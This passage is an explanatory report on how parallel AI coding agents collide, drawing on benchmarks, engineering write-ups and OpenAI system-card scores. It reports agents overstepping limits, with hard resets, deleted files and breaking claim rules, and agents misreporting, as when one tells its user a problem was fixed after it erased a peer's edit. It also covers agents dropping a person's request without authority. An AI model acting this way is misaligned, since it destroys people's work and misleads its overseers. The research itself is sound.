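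A failure closely resembling the sorting example involved Jinja, a Python library for filling in templates. Its `groupby` filter can group a list of users by city, for example. One agent had to add a `case_sensitive` option, which controls whether "CA" and "ca" are grouped separately. The other agent had to add a `reverse` option to the same function. They exchanged more than 3,000 words in ten messages, almost all about which lines each would edit. The first agent said that `case_sensitive` should be off by default, to match Jinja's existing sort filter. The second added both options to its own version and reported that `case_sensitive` was on by default. Neither agent noticed the mismatch, and the task failed.

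Khatua and colleagues describe this as good spatial coordination (where to edit) with no semantic coordination (what the code should do). The prompt probably encouraged this, since it contained repeated requests for line numbers but no instruction to compare defaults or expected results. In a case like this, an agent would do better to send an example, such as a short list of users and the groups the code should produce from it.

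A language model sorted all the failed runs by their main symptom. The most common symptoms were agents duplicating each other's work (33.2%) and incompatible designs (29.7%), followed by repetitive messages (14.7%) and unanswered questions (8.7%). The researchers also looked for underlying causes in 50 failed runs. In 42%, an agent knew its partner's plan but worked as if the partner's code wouldn't exist. In 32%, an agent broke a promise or made one that its partner couldn't check, and in the remaining 26%, communication broke down.

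Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reproduces an exchange in which one agent warned its partner that they would conflict if both added the first agent's `guid` type. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including that type. According to Khatua and colleagues, the partner's copy survived the merge, but its text pattern lacked the curly braces the tests required. Hao Zhu, a lead author, told Stanford HAI that models are "trained not to use language in a social manner". The researchers think agents will have to learn collaboration in training and that better prompts won't be enough.

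ParallACT gives some reason to doubt that. Its agents stayed on topic and often tried to keep their agreements, and much of what went wrong was practical: they read messages too late or both edited the same function. The hand-off results show the same models can build on a peer's work when that work is visible to them. But ParallACT used newer models, so the difference may partly reflect progress since 2025.

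Late reading can't be the whole explanation either, because in CooperBench each message appeared automatically in the recipient's next prompt and success didn't improve. A harness that delivers messages promptly would fix one fault in the ParallACT runs, but the agents would still have to agree on the right details and on who writes the code.

Both studies found that a single agent with both requests did better than two agents working in parallel, and that the parallel agents' code often failed even when it merged cleanly. Splitting the work doesn't have to cause so many failures. In the version of CooperBench presented at a conference in October 2026, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks, while agents under the same constraints solved three. Even when each agent could build its own feature alone, pairs of the best models failed about half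 the time. The same version lists difficulty with version control tools among the main causes of failure, so giving Maria's agent access to Tom's branch might not be enough.

The absolute scores in CooperBench are probably too low. *Relic*, whose system turns repeated problems into binding team rules, excluded 183 of the 652 pairs as broken, and its two agents solved 371 of the remaining 469 (79.1%). That figure isn't directly comparable to GPT-5's 28%, because the tasks and the system differ. On the 47 pairs where *Relic* could compare results from the same model, two agents solved 28 and a single agent solved 26. Two agents can therefore match one on this kind of task, but a difference of two pairs is too small to show that they do better.

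### Requests that cannot both be met

In both benchmarks, every pair of requests has a solution that satisfies both people. Khatua and colleagues checked each set of features and ruled out inherently incompatible specifications. The results therefore don't show what agents do when no joint solution exists.

Suppose that instead of a Z-to-A option, Tom wants capital letters first, because his customer list has to match one from an older system. Maria still wants "adams" before "Baker", but Tom's request would put "Baker" first. The program prints only one list, so the agents can't write code that satisfies both requests, however well they communicate.

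An agent can often recognise such a case by turning each request into a test. If the two tests require different results from the same input under the same settings, the requests can't both be met as they stand. If they don't, the conflict may be only in how the agents wrote the code, as it was with the original sorting line.

Adding a setting sometimes reconciles two clashing requests. If Maria uses a screen and Tom exports a file, each can have their own order. But if they both look at the same list, someone still has to choose the default, which is what Maria and Tom disagree about. The Ansible pair avoided this problem because whoever requested dotted names asked for the option to be off by default, so that existing uses would keep working. An agent that invents a setting to settle a dispute has no such instruction, and its choice of default may give one person what they asked for but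 not the other.

Other requests conflict only partly. Maria might want the customer list to open faster, while Tom wants the program to verify every address before showing the list. A compromise could give each of them part of what they want, but an agent can't tell from the code how long Maria would wait or how many unverified addresses Tom would accept.

Only the principals, or someone with authority over both of them, such as the person in charge of the project, can settle these cases. If the two agents agreed to drop one request, they would be making a decision that neither had the authority to make. A withdrawal like those in ParallACT is harmless when the remaining agent implements both requests, but here it would drop one person's request, possibly without that person finding out.

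Hand-offs have a similar problem. If Tom's agent works second and simply makes its own tests pass, Tom gets his way because his agent finished last. Maria's agent may already have told her that the job was done.

An agent whose request can't be reconciled with another agent's should therefore leave the disputed behaviour as it is, finish any part of its task that doesn't depend on that behaviour, and ask its principal. The question is easy to answer if it includes a small example: "Tom's export needs Baker before adams, and you asked for adams before Baker. Both use the same list. Which order should it have, or should I make two lists?" Maria can say what she wants, but she may need to talk to Tom before her agent changes the order in his export.

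Maria's agent may see only Tom's code, without the request behind it. A line that sorts capital letters first might be there for the older system, or it might just be Python's default, which nobody chose. The agent can look for a test, a comment or an issue that explains the line, and ask if it finds none. But it should look for a joint solution before it interrupts anyone, because all 85 contradictory pairs in ParallACT have one, even though they all produce edits that clash.

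## Keeping agents out of each other's way

The easiest way to protect Maria's edit is to make a second copy of the files. Stronger measures let agents claim tasks, plan the work in advance, or test the combined code before it reaches the main branch.

### Separate worktrees

A git worktree is an extra working directory attached to a repository, with its own branch, files and staging area. If Maria's and Tom's agents had each worked in their own worktree, they would not have overwritten or staged each other's edits. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) recommends worktrees as the safest default when several sessions edit at once.

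A new worktree starts from a commit, so it lacks any changes Maria hasn't committed. The coding assistant in *KISS Sorcar* (2026) copies those changes into the worktree and commits them there as a baseline. When merging, it transfers only the changes the agent made after that baseline.

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes having Claude translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, into Rust. Many Claude sessions started in one directory, without separate worktrees. About two minutes in, one session ran `git stash`, which puts away the directory's uncommitted changes. Another ran `git stash pop`, which brings them back, and then a session ran `git reset --hard`, which throws them away. Each command is reasonable for an agent that has the directory to itself. Sumner didn't have the disk space for a worktree per agent, so he told the agents to use git only to commit specific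 files. He later spread 64 agents over four worktrees.

An agent working in a worktree can still run commands in other directories. *Why AI coding agents still overwrite each other's work* (Popular AI, 2026) describes two complaints from Claude Code users. One said an agent gave up on its worktree and ran a hard reset in the main directory, which erased about two days of uncommitted work. The other said an automatic cleanup deleted worktrees containing changes the agents had failed to commit. These individual reports don't show how often such losses happen.

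### Containers

A container gives an agent its own processes, file system and network. Separate containers would have prevented the collision in `/tmp/t1`, where two subagents deleted each other's test data, because each subagent would have had its own `/tmp`. But containers can still share a database or a folder on the host machine, and agents can overwrite each other's data there. In *AI agent collisions*, Hall (2026) recommends giving each agent its own database, test data and network ports. Where that isn't practical, he would let only one agent at a time write to the shared resource and show that agent's name to the others.

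Worktrees and containers don't affect what the agents decide to build. Maria's and Tom's agents could work in complete isolation and still write two incompatible sorting lines, or build the same feature twice.

### Claiming a task

Claims are meant to prevent duplicated work. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, combined them with containers in early 2026, when he had 16 Claude agents write a compiler for the programming language C. The procedure that Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, describes has three steps:

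1. The agent starts with a fresh copy of the shared repository and chooses a task that nobody has claimed.
2. It claims the task by adding a file such as `current_tasks/parse_if_statement.txt` and pushing this to the shared repository.
3. It does the work, merges in the other agents' changes, pushes the result and removes the claim.

Two agents can claim the same task in their own copies, but the shared repository accepts only the first push. It rejects the second because that agent's copy is now out of date. When the second agent updates its copy, it finds the first agent's claim and has to pick another task.

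The claim has to be atomic, meaning that it either succeeds or fails in a single step. If agents first checked for an existing claim and then wrote their own, two agents could both check before either wrote one. UT Austin's slides on parallel agents make the claim with `mkdir`, which creates a directory and fails if the directory already exists.

Carlini's agents remove their own claims on tasks, so a claim would stay in place if its holder crashed. He once saw an agent accidentally kill its own process. One remedy is a lease, which is a claim that expires unless its holder keeps renewing it. If the holder crashes, the lease runs out and another agent can take the task.

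But a slow agent can look like a crashed one. Suppose Maria's agent has a ten-minute lease on the sorting code and spends fifteen minutes running tests without renewing it. Tom's agent takes over the lease, and then Maria's agent writes its change anyway. *Claim Plane* (Nikolaev, 2026) prevents this with a fencing token, a number that goes up with every new lease. If Maria's agent holds number 7 and Tom's holds number 8, the system rejects any write that carries a 7. This works only if every write goes through the program that checks the numbers. If an agent can write straight to disk, Claim Plane can only check its changes afterwards, before they are merged.

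Agents also have to decide how many files to claim, since an agent that claims too few may later need one that another agent holds, and an agent that claims too many keeps others waiting. Nikolaev lets an agent list files it might need without reserving them. The agent gets each file when it first tries to write to it, provided no other agent's claim conflicts. He tested this on six pairs of CooperBench tasks. When agents reserved everything at the start, all six pairs succeeded, but the two tasks in each pair had to run one after the other. The flexible version ran three pairs in parallel, and three of the six succeeded. Simply running the two tasks in each pair in sequence succeeded on four. With so few pairs, these differences could easily be due to chance.

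### What happened to locks in practice

Locks worked poorly when Cursor used them to coordinate its agents. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026) describes agents that chose their own tasks using a shared file, which they had to lock before updating. Some held the lock too long or forgot to release it, some failed while holding it, and some changed the file without locking it. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three would have. Lin's follow-up, *Towards self-driving codebases*, adds that more prompting didn't help.

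The design probably made this worse, because all twenty agents needed the same lock. Carlini's agents each claimed a separate task, so they had no reason to wait for each other while there were plenty of tasks. Claiming tasks stopped helping when they started compiling the Linux kernel, which was effectively one big task. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by having GCC, an established compiler, compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and having the new compiler compile the rest. Different agents then ran into different bugs, which divided the work between them.

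Lin's team also tried letting agents read freely and rejecting a write if the file had changed since the agent read it. This was more robust, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes.

*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on ten workloads, not all of them coding, in which agents competed for the same data. With locks, the agents were only 1.04 times as fast as when working one at a time, and they often deadlocked, each waiting for something the other had locked. Rejecting outdated work and starting again was slower than working one at a time (0.93 times the speed) and used 1.83 times as many tokens, because a single clash could throw away minutes of work. With no coordination, only 13% of trials succeeded.

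Even a perfect system of write claims would miss some errors. In one of Lyu and colleagues' examples, an agent lists the services running a faulty version and repairs them, while another makes a test copy of one of those services. The second agent reads the version number just before the repair, and the copy doesn't exist yet when the first agent makes its list. The agents never write to the same thing and both report success, but the copy is left running the faulty version.

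### A shared record of the work

A lease also doesn't tell an agent that a task is already finished. Maria's agent could complete a task and release its lease, and Tom's agent could then claim the same task and do it again. Sarkar's grite, an open-source coordination tool, adds a shared record of which tasks are complete. He compared three arrangements using 32 simulated agents:

| Arrangement | Completed work that repeated a finished task | Conflicting updates | Different tasks completed per round |
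|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 78% | 410 | 2.33 |
| Leases only | 64% | 138 | 3.84 |
| Leases and shared record | 0% | 48 | 8.00 |

Useful throughput more than tripled, but the agents were simple scripts that chose from an abstract list of tasks and wrote no code. The scripts in the last group always skipped tasks marked complete, so the fall to 0% follows almost directly from the design. A real agent might ignore the record, or do the same job under a different name. It might also avoid some of the 78% without any record, by noticing that the feature is already in the code. Leases alone left most of the duplication in place, which is the more useful finding.

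Agents also update the record at the same time, and some trackers lose data when they do. Suppose a tracker keeps one entry per task in a file, and Maria's agent adds the label "sorting" to an entry while Tom's agent adds "export". If the tracker keeps only the newer version of the entry, one of the labels is lost.

With grite, each change is a separate event in a log, and agents only add to the log. To merge two copies of the log, grite combines their events and rebuilds the entry from all of them in a fixed order, so both agents' labels survive. If both agents change the title, the later title wins, but the earlier one stays in the log. Each event's identifier is a code computed from its contents, which exposes any tampering, and agents can sign their events to show who made them. Grite keeps the log inside git but outside the working tree, so it travels with the repository and agents don't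 overwrite it when they edit files.

This way of merging suits labels better than code. *AgentRoom* (Cho and Lee, 2026) uses a related technique to merge agents' simultaneous edits to the same file character by character. This keeps all the text, but if two agents write incompatible versions of a function's first line, both versions end up in the file and the program won't compile.

### Planning before anyone edits

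A planner can separate the tasks before the agents start. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (Muku, 2026) describes one that takes a list of the files each task will change and the interfaces each task relies on. Tasks that share no files can run at the same time. If one task changes something that another uses, the planner merges that change first. For example, if Maria's agent will make `find_customers` return a list, the planner tells Tom's agent to write code that expects a list, and merges Maria's branch before Tom's.

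Muku's benchmark, NP-Bench, compares the planner with no coordination and with warnings. In nine scripted scenarios, the merged code worked in one without coordination, four with warnings and all nine with the planner. Merge conflicts totaled 13, 12 and 0, respectively.

Warnings helped so little because the system can't detect an edit until an agent has made it. If Maria's and Tom's agents change the same function within seconds of each other, Tom's agent has already written its version by the time the warning arrives. When one task started after the other, the warning came in time and worked as well as the plan.

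In these scenarios, a script made the safe edit whenever it had a timely warning or an instruction from the planner. The result therefore shows when the information arrived, but not whether a real agent would have used it. Muku also wrote the file lists by hand. With accurate lists and agents that always followed instructions, the planner was certain to avoid conflicts.

In a smaller test with real agents, one agent changed an invoice field from dollars to cents, and another wrote code that used the field. With the planner, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in all 15 runs, GPT-5-Codex in all 5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in 3 of 5. None succeeded with only a warning. But the warning was something like "a teammate may be editing X", while the plan described the new field exactly, so the test can't separate the effect of earlier information from that of better information.

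Better information may matter a lot, because even a late warning can help an agent repair its work. Lyu and colleagues' system notifies an agent of changes, lets it redo only the affected steps, and reverses any writes that happened in the wrong order. It was 1.4 times as fast as running agents one at a time, and its results were nearly as accurate.

Getting the file lists is still difficult. Tom's request for a Z-to-A option doesn't mention a file, and Muku's planner can't work one out from the request. When tasks clearly overlap, running them in sequence may be simpler, since in ParallACT hand-offs did nearly as well as a single agent.

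### Planners in very large projects

After its trouble with locks, Cursor switched to having planner agents divide up the work. Worker agents each completed one task in their own copy of the repository without talking to each other. In January, Lin reported hundreds of workers pushing to one branch with few conflicts.

The design worked less well when Cursor later had agents rebuild the database program SQLite. Lin reports in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that a run of the older system with the model Grok 4.5 produced more than 70,000 merge conflicts in under two hours, including 7,771 in one file. Planners that didn't know about each other had designed the same parts separately, and the project ended up with three packages for handling SQL, the database's query language.

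A newer version of Cursor's system had fewer than a thousand conflicts in four hours. Its planners have to make sure no two branches of the plan settle the same design question, and they record their decisions in shared documents. When a file gets too large, the system blocks changes to it while another agent splits it up. Cursor made these changes all at once, so it isn't clear which helped most.

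Files that many agents edit cause conflicts in small projects too. The documentation for Bernstein, a tool for running coding agents, describes merging the work of ten agents from ten worktrees. Three of the merges conflicted in the same file, where each agent had registered a new command. Each conflict took less than two minutes to fix, because the right fix was to keep both additions. Giving each command its own registration file would have avoided the conflicts.

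### Merge queues

A merge queue is the last check before the main branch. It takes finished changes in order, combines each with the latest main branch and whatever is ahead of it, and runs the tests on the result. If the tests fail, the change isn't merged. Tom's code that needs a dictionary from Maria's function might pass its tests on his own branch, but it would fail in the queue once that function returned a list, as long as a test covered that code.

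The queue can't catch problems the tests don't cover, and by the time it rejects a change, an agent has already done the work. Textual conflicts are worth checking for earlier. Subramanian and colleagues found that a trial merge took a median of 0.02 seconds, so a team can try every pair of branches instead of predicting which ones will conflict. Running the full tests on every pair would take much longer.

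Carlini found that conflicts between agents' changes were frequent but that Claude could resolve them. Lin said much the same of Cursor's worker agents in January, but he later reported that they tended to overwrite the other agent's change or give up their own. Cursor now gives the conflict to a separate agent that has no stake in either change.

A single checkpoint can also slow everything down. Cursor removed an "integrator" agent that all work had to pass through because hundreds of workers were waiting on it. Requiring every commit to be fully correct caused similar delays, since one small error could stop the whole system while many agents rushed to fix it. Cursor now accepts a few errors and suggests fixing them on a separate branch before release. Cursor's approach suits an experiment with hundreds of agents better than it suits Maria and Tom's program, where a queue would rarely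 be long and people depend on the main branch working.

### Agents from different vendors

Maria can put her agent in a worktree or container regardless of what Tom uses. If the project requires all changes to go through a merge queue, that rule applies to every vendor's agents. But claims and plans work only if both agents can see them and choose to follow them.

Making claims visible to different agents is fairly easy. AgentRoom provides its claims and messages through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Cho and Lee ran it with Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Muku's system connects to Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode. Since grite keeps its log in git, any agent with the repository and the grite program can use the log.

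Getting agents to follow the rules is harder. AgentRoom refuses a second claim on a file, but it doesn't stop an agent from writing to the file anyway. Cho and Lee found that agents typically broke the rules when a teammate stalled. Sarkar's leases are also voluntary, and he has not yet measured what happens when some agents ignore them. He says the next step is a trial on real projects with agents from at least two vendors.

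Coordination can still be worthwhile when agents follow the rules imperfectly. Cho and Lee had pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents build a financial ledger, and a model graded the results from 0 to 1. Pairs using AgentRoom averaged 0.669, compared with 0.544 for a single agent. Pairs that worked separately averaged 0.456, partly because the script that combined their work kept only the newer version of any file both agents had written. Git would have reported a conflict, so the low score reflects careless merging more than the use of separate copies. The experiment did not pair agents from different vendors.

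For a mixed team, Hall suggests a visible list of who is changing which shared interface, when they expect to finish and where the result will appear. Before it starts, each agent declares what it expects to change, and it stops to ask if it later needs something that belongs to another task. The agents don't need a common planner, but someone has to set up each one to read the list. If nobody has done that for Tom's agent, it can still change the sorting line that Maria has claimed, and the two changes won't come together until the merge.

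## What agents do with changes they did not make

When no coordination tool keeps two agents apart, whether one agent's work survives depends on what the other does when it finds it. Suppose Maria's and Tom's agents share a directory again, and Tom's agent replaces the sorting line while Maria's agent is still writing its test. When the test fails, Maria's agent opens the file and finds `sorted(names, reverse=descending)`.

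The agent's context doesn't mention Tom. The last version of the file it saw contained its own edit, so it concludes that the edit didn't save or that it made a mistake. It puts `sorted(names, key=str.lower)` back, the test passes, and it tells Maria that it fixed a problem. Tom's `descending` setting is still in the file but no longer does anything.

### How the work disappears

Maria's agent deliberately removed Tom's line because it was wrong about where the line came from. Better judgement could have saved Tom's edit.

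Judgement doesn't help when a stale write causes a lost update. Suppose Maria's agent reads a whole file at 2:00, Tom's agent adds a line at 2:05, and Maria's agent writes its own copy back at 2:10. This erases Tom's line, which Maria's agent never read. A harness can prevent this by refusing to write to a file that has changed since the agent last read it. Lin's team tried this check at Cursor.

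An agent can also commit a peer's unfinished work by accident. *I told a sub-agent to check before committing. Minutes later, I didn't* describes an agent that warned a subagent to check the staging area before each commit, because other agents might be using the same repository. Minutes later, the first agent added two files in that repository and committed without checking. The commit included 32 files' worth of deletions that two other agents had staged while their work was still in progress. `git add` adds to whatever is already in the staging area, and a plain `git commit` saves all of it.

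This mistake did no lasting damage, because the replacement already contained the deleted material. The narrator had skipped the check because two documentation files seemed harmless, and now recommends running it before every commit. Sumner's instruction to commit only specific files would also have prevented the mistake, since git then leaves everything else out of the commit.

Some git commands erase another agent's edits as a side effect. *A Claude Code subagent wrote 25 posts into our working tree* (rulestack, 2026) describes one such loss on 15 September. A subagent added 25 drafts to a file during its parent session's rebase, which reapplies commits on top of newer ones. The rebase had stopped at a conflict, and the parent ran `git rebase --skip` to leave out the conflicting commit. That command also discarded the uncommitted drafts. rulestack recovered them only because the subagent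 had left a copy outside the repository.

### Edits in the middle of a task

*Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tests what agents do when the code changes while they are working on it. In its benchmark, SWE-Touch, the changes come from a simulated user, not a peer agent. Users made changes in 59% of the real coding sessions analysed in the paper.

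SWE-Touch uses 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in Python projects. Each bug has a known repair and tests that check for it. Tan and colleagues prepared and ran each task in four steps:

1. They ran three models on the task and recorded which lines the models edited or read, to find the code that mattered most.
2. They had a separate agent write a small, plausible but mistaken edit to that code. The edits averaged seven changed lines.
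3. They checked that the edit didn't fix the bug, and that the known repair either failed or no longer fitted the code once the edit was in place.
4. When the agent under test reached that code, they inserted the edit along with a message from a simulated user who was sure it was right. They did this up to three times per run.

For eight tasks they found no suitable edit and sent only messages.

One of the bugs was in a Django function that renames a record. The function saved the record to the default database even when the program was updating a different one. The fix is one line that names the right database. The simulated user's edit made the function stop early for every database except the default. GLM 5.1 fixed the line correctly but left the user's edit above it, so the function never reached the fixed line for the other databases.

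Across nine models, the edits lowered the average success rate by 7.7 percentage points. The drop ranged from 1.3 points for GPT-5.5 to 16.5 for Qwen3-Coder-480B.

| Model | Solved alone | Solved with conflicting edits | Change in tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2% | 83.3% | +38% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.5% | 79.2% | −15% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 76.5% | 62.7% | +5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.7% | 66.2% | +5% |
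| Qwen 3.7 Max | 75.2% | 70.3% | +1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74.8% | 63.8% | +15% |
| GLM 5.1 | 72.7% | 68.3% | +26% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 70.3% | 64.3% | −6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 57.2% | 40.7% | +6% |

The two best models lost the fewest points when someone edited their code. Among the rest, a model's score when working alone was a poor guide to how well it would handle the edits. MiniMax M2.7 fell from third place to eighth. Seven of the nine models used more tokens when their code was edited, but the extra work didn't reliably help. DeepSeek V4 Pro used 15% more tokens and still lost 11 points, while GPT-5.5 used fewer and lost almost nothing.

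Tan and colleagues then had a model classify 526 runs in which an agent failed a task that it had solved alone. In 63.3% of them, the user's mistaken code was still active at the end. In another 13.9%, the agent had replaced it with other incorrect code, and in 11.6% it had corrected only part of the connected code. Claude Opus 4.8 failed differently from most models, leaving the user's code active in only 17.2% of its failures but writing a wrong replacement in 37.9%.

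The interruption itself did little harm. When the researchers inserted a small edit that was a step towards the repair, the average success rate of seven models fell by only 0.1 points, compared with 7.2 points when they inserted conflicting edits. They inserted the helpful edit only once per run, but in a separate trial a single conflicting edit lowered MiniMax M2.7's success rate by 12 points, so the repetition of conflicting edits can't explain the whole difference.

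Telling the agent about the edit didn't reliably help either. In a trial with four models, inserting the edits silently lowered scores by 1.0 to 9.5 points, and adding the user's message improved the result only for GLM 5.1. But the user vouched for wrong code in that message, so the trial doesn't show whether a neutral notice that the file had changed would help.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 mistook the user's messages for a prompt injection and ignored them without checking what had happened to the file. It correctly fixed the original bug but never removed the user's code, and the final file contained three copies of that code.

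SWE-Touch is a poor guide to how Maria's agent should treat Tom's line, because the benchmark's edits are deliberately wrong. To succeed, an agent usually has to remove or work around code that its own user has asked it to keep. Stopping to explain the conflict doesn't help, because the simulated user only becomes more insistent. Claude Opus 4.8 typically removed the edits with `git checkout` or `git stash`. In a directory shared by several people's agents, either command could also remove a peer's uncommitted work.

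### When one agent takes over from another

A hand-off gives a fairer picture, because the second agent finds code that really does serve someone else's request. Mediratta and colleagues compared the text of the files after each turn in their ParallACT hand-offs, and defined three measures:

- *Survival* is the share of the first agent's added lines that are still in the final code.
- An *overwrite* is a hand-off in which an agent removes at least half of the lines that the previous agent had just added.
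- A *redo* can occur only when the agents take several turns. One agent removes at least three of the other's lines, and the other puts them back on its next turn.

On complementary pairs, where the two changes have to fit together, 95% of the first agent's lines survived and 5% of hand-offs were overwrites. On contradictory pairs, where both requests need changes to the same code, survival fell to 79% and overwrites rose to 23%.

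When the second agent overwrote the first agent's code, the first agent's request passed its tests in 37% of runs, compared with 73% when there was no overwrite. Both requests passed in 26% of runs with an overwrite and 55% without. The second agent's request passed about as often either way, so removing the first agent's code didn't seem to help the second agent.

These measures depend on exact text and can count good work as an overwrite. If Maria's agent adds only `sorted(names, key=str.lower)` and Tom's agent turns it into `sorted(names, key=str.lower, reverse=descending)`, survival is zero, even though both people get what they asked for. Some of the 37% were probably cases like this. Difficult pairs may also cause both more overwriting and more failures, so overwriting may not explain the whole gap between 37% and 73%.

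Mediratta and colleagues expected agents to preserve more of each other's work if they could see who had written it. In some runs they therefore showed each agent the history of the other's edits. The opposite happened: overwrites rose from 15% to 30% of hand-offs, and redos from 15% to 39% of the runs with several turns. (The 23% for contradictory pairs lies between 15% and 30%, so it probably covers runs with and without history.)

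The agents' transcripts suggest a reason. An agent that saw an edit under another agent's name often compared it with its own request and mistook it for a failed attempt at the same task. For example, Tom's agent has to add an option to sort from Z to A. If the history shows that another agent has just changed `sorted(names)` to `sorted(names, key=str.lower)`, the edit looks like a failed attempt to change the order. Without the history, Tom's agent sees `key=str.lower` as the way the program sorts names and can add to it.

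History also made it easier for an agent to restore its own earlier version. Agents used `git checkout` or `git revert` in 31% of the redos with history and in 7% of those without it.

The extra overwriting reduced joint success less than these figures might suggest. In a single hand-off on contradictory pairs, history lowered Claude Opus 4.8's success rate from 54% to 50% and the open-weight average from 60% to 53%. On complementary pairs, Opus stayed at 77%. With history, however, an agent's request was more likely to pass when that agent went last.

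An agent therefore needs to know why another agent wrote a line, not just that it did. A history that showed the request next to each edit might work better. Tom's agent could then see that someone had asked for the sorting to ignore capitals, and would have less reason to treat the line as a mistake. ParallACT didn't test such a history.

### Training models to leave edits alone

OpenAI found a similar problem in its own models and tried to fix it through training. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026), a safety report released with the model, describes earlier Codex models as more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits. These include hard resets, like the one in Sumner's project, and `rm -rf`, which deletes whole directories.

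OpenAI addressed this with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good behaviour on practice tasks. While GPT-5.3-Codex worked on a task, a second model played a user who made conflicting edits. GPT-5.3-Codex received a reward if it didn't revert them. OpenAI also told the model in Codex's prompt to clarify conflicting edits with the user before continuing.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives scores for this model and its successors, on a scale from 0 to 1:

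| Model | Avoided destructive actions | Reverted its own work perfectly | Preserved the user's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

The score in the first column rises clearly from GPT-5.2-Codex to GPT-5.3-Codex, but a model that scores 0.88 could still lose a good deal of work. In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, thezvi points out that a few commands cause most of the serious trouble, and suggests making the model stop and consider whether it needs one of them before running it.

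The other two columns come from a harder test, in which the model has to undo its own changes at the end of a long session without touching the user's. GPT-5.3-Codex did even worse at this than its predecessor. Rewarding it for leaving the user's edits alone evidently hadn't taught it to tell those edits from its own. OpenAI has since trained its models on undoing their own changes too, but GPT-5.5 did it perfectly only about half the time.

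Scores for avoiding damage then fell slightly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports a score of 0.83 for the largest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, against 0.88 for GPT-5.5 in the same comparison. The two smaller models, Terra and Luna, scored 0.81 and 0.73. OpenAI had tested and released its earlier models with extra prompts urging caution, but it trained the GPT-5.6 models to work without them. Some of the drop may come from that change.

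An agent can avoid overwriting anything by doing nothing, so OpenAI also reported how often the models finished a difficult task correctly without overwriting the wrong data. The best models, Sol and GPT-5.5, both scored 0.44, so they failed more than half the time. This measure is more useful to Maria and Tom, who want their tasks done and their files intact. However, the test deliberately places edits where the model might overwrite them, so failures should be much rarer in ordinary work.

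*The Agentic Blast Radius* reports that in simulations of OpenAI's internal use, Sol took unauthorised destructive actions at a rate of 0.019%, compared with 0.003% for GPT-5.5. The article also collects complaints from developers in July 2026 that Sol had deleted their files, including nearly everything on one person's Mac. In all the reported cases, the agent had full access to the computer. The article recommends a sandbox, which stops an agent from writing outside the project directory. A sandbox would protect Maria's home folder but not Tom's uncommitted edits, because they are inside the project directory, where her agent has permission to write.

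OpenAI says its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, is significantly less likely than Sol to take potentially destructive actions, including ones that lose data. The tests behind this claim covered web browsing and professional computer work, so the improvement may not apply to code that someone else is editing.

### Whether the training carries over to a peer's edits

The GPT-5.5 card mentions that a workspace may contain ongoing changes from "users or even other agents". But OpenAI trained the models to protect a simulated user's work, and its scores don't separate a user's edits from another agent's.

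An uncommitted line in a shared directory has no author's name on it, so a model that has learned to leave unfamiliar edits alone will probably treat a line written by Tom's agent much like one that Maria typed.

The protection may be weaker if the model can tell that the edit isn't its user's. Maria has authority over her agent, but Tom's agent doesn't, so a model that learned to protect edits because they came from its user might be less likely to protect edits from Tom's agent. ParallACT's history result adds to this worry because agents overwrote more when they saw another agent's name on the edits. But ParallACT didn't test OpenAI's models, which might behave differently after this training.

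SWE-Touch gives some evidence that the habit of preserving edits depends on the situation, even when the edits come from the user. GPT-5.5 had this training, yet Tan and colleagues found that it removed or worked against the user's last edit in nine of ten sampled runs. It may have been right to do so, because the edits broke the task. The runs also used a different harness, without Codex's prompt. Still, a high score for preserving edits in OpenAI's test doesn't guarantee that the model will preserve them everywhere.

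The training also doesn't cover every way of losing work. Rewarding a model for not reverting edits doesn't help with edits it never saw, so the harness still has to handle stale writes. The reward may not stop an agent from committing files that a peer had staged either, since that doesn't revert anything.

OpenAI's remedy also includes asking the user, but this works less well when another agent made the edit. Maria can explain an unexpected line that she typed herself, but she may not recognise one that Tom's agent wrote. She might assume that her own agent made a mistake and tell it to remove the line. Her agent would do better to tell her that the line could be someone else's work, and to leave it in place until she has checked.

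Carry-over would be fairly easy to test directly. Researchers could insert the same edit into the same task and tell the model that the user made it, that another person's agent made it, or nothing about its source. If the model reverted the edit equally often in all three cases, the training would probably protect Tom's work as much as Maria's.

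## Which written instructions an agent should follow

A peer agent can leave instructions in a repository as well as code. Suppose Maria tells her agent to make the sorting ignore capital letters by using `str.lower`. The repository's AGENTS.md tells agents to compare text with `str.casefold`, a Python method that also treats the German "ß" as "ss". And Tom's agent has left a comment above the sorting line:

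```
# Agents: do not change this sort. The export needs capitals first.
names = sorted(names)
```

Each of the three instructions leads to a different line of code. They all reach the agent as text in its context, so it has to work out where each one came from and how much authority that source has over its work.

### Where instructions come from

| Where the agent finds an instruction | Who usually writes it | Could Tom's agent write it? |
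|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The harness's maker, or a company building on the model | No |
| Maria's messages | Maria | No |
| Maria's personal instruction file | Maria | Only with access to her home directory |
| The repository's instruction files | The team | Yes, in a commit |
| Code comments | Whoever edits the code | Yes |
| Issues and pull request comments | Anyone with access, which on a public project can mean anyone | Yes |
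| Tool output, such as a test log | A program, which may repeat text from any file | Yes, indirectly |
| Messages between agents | Another agent | Yes |

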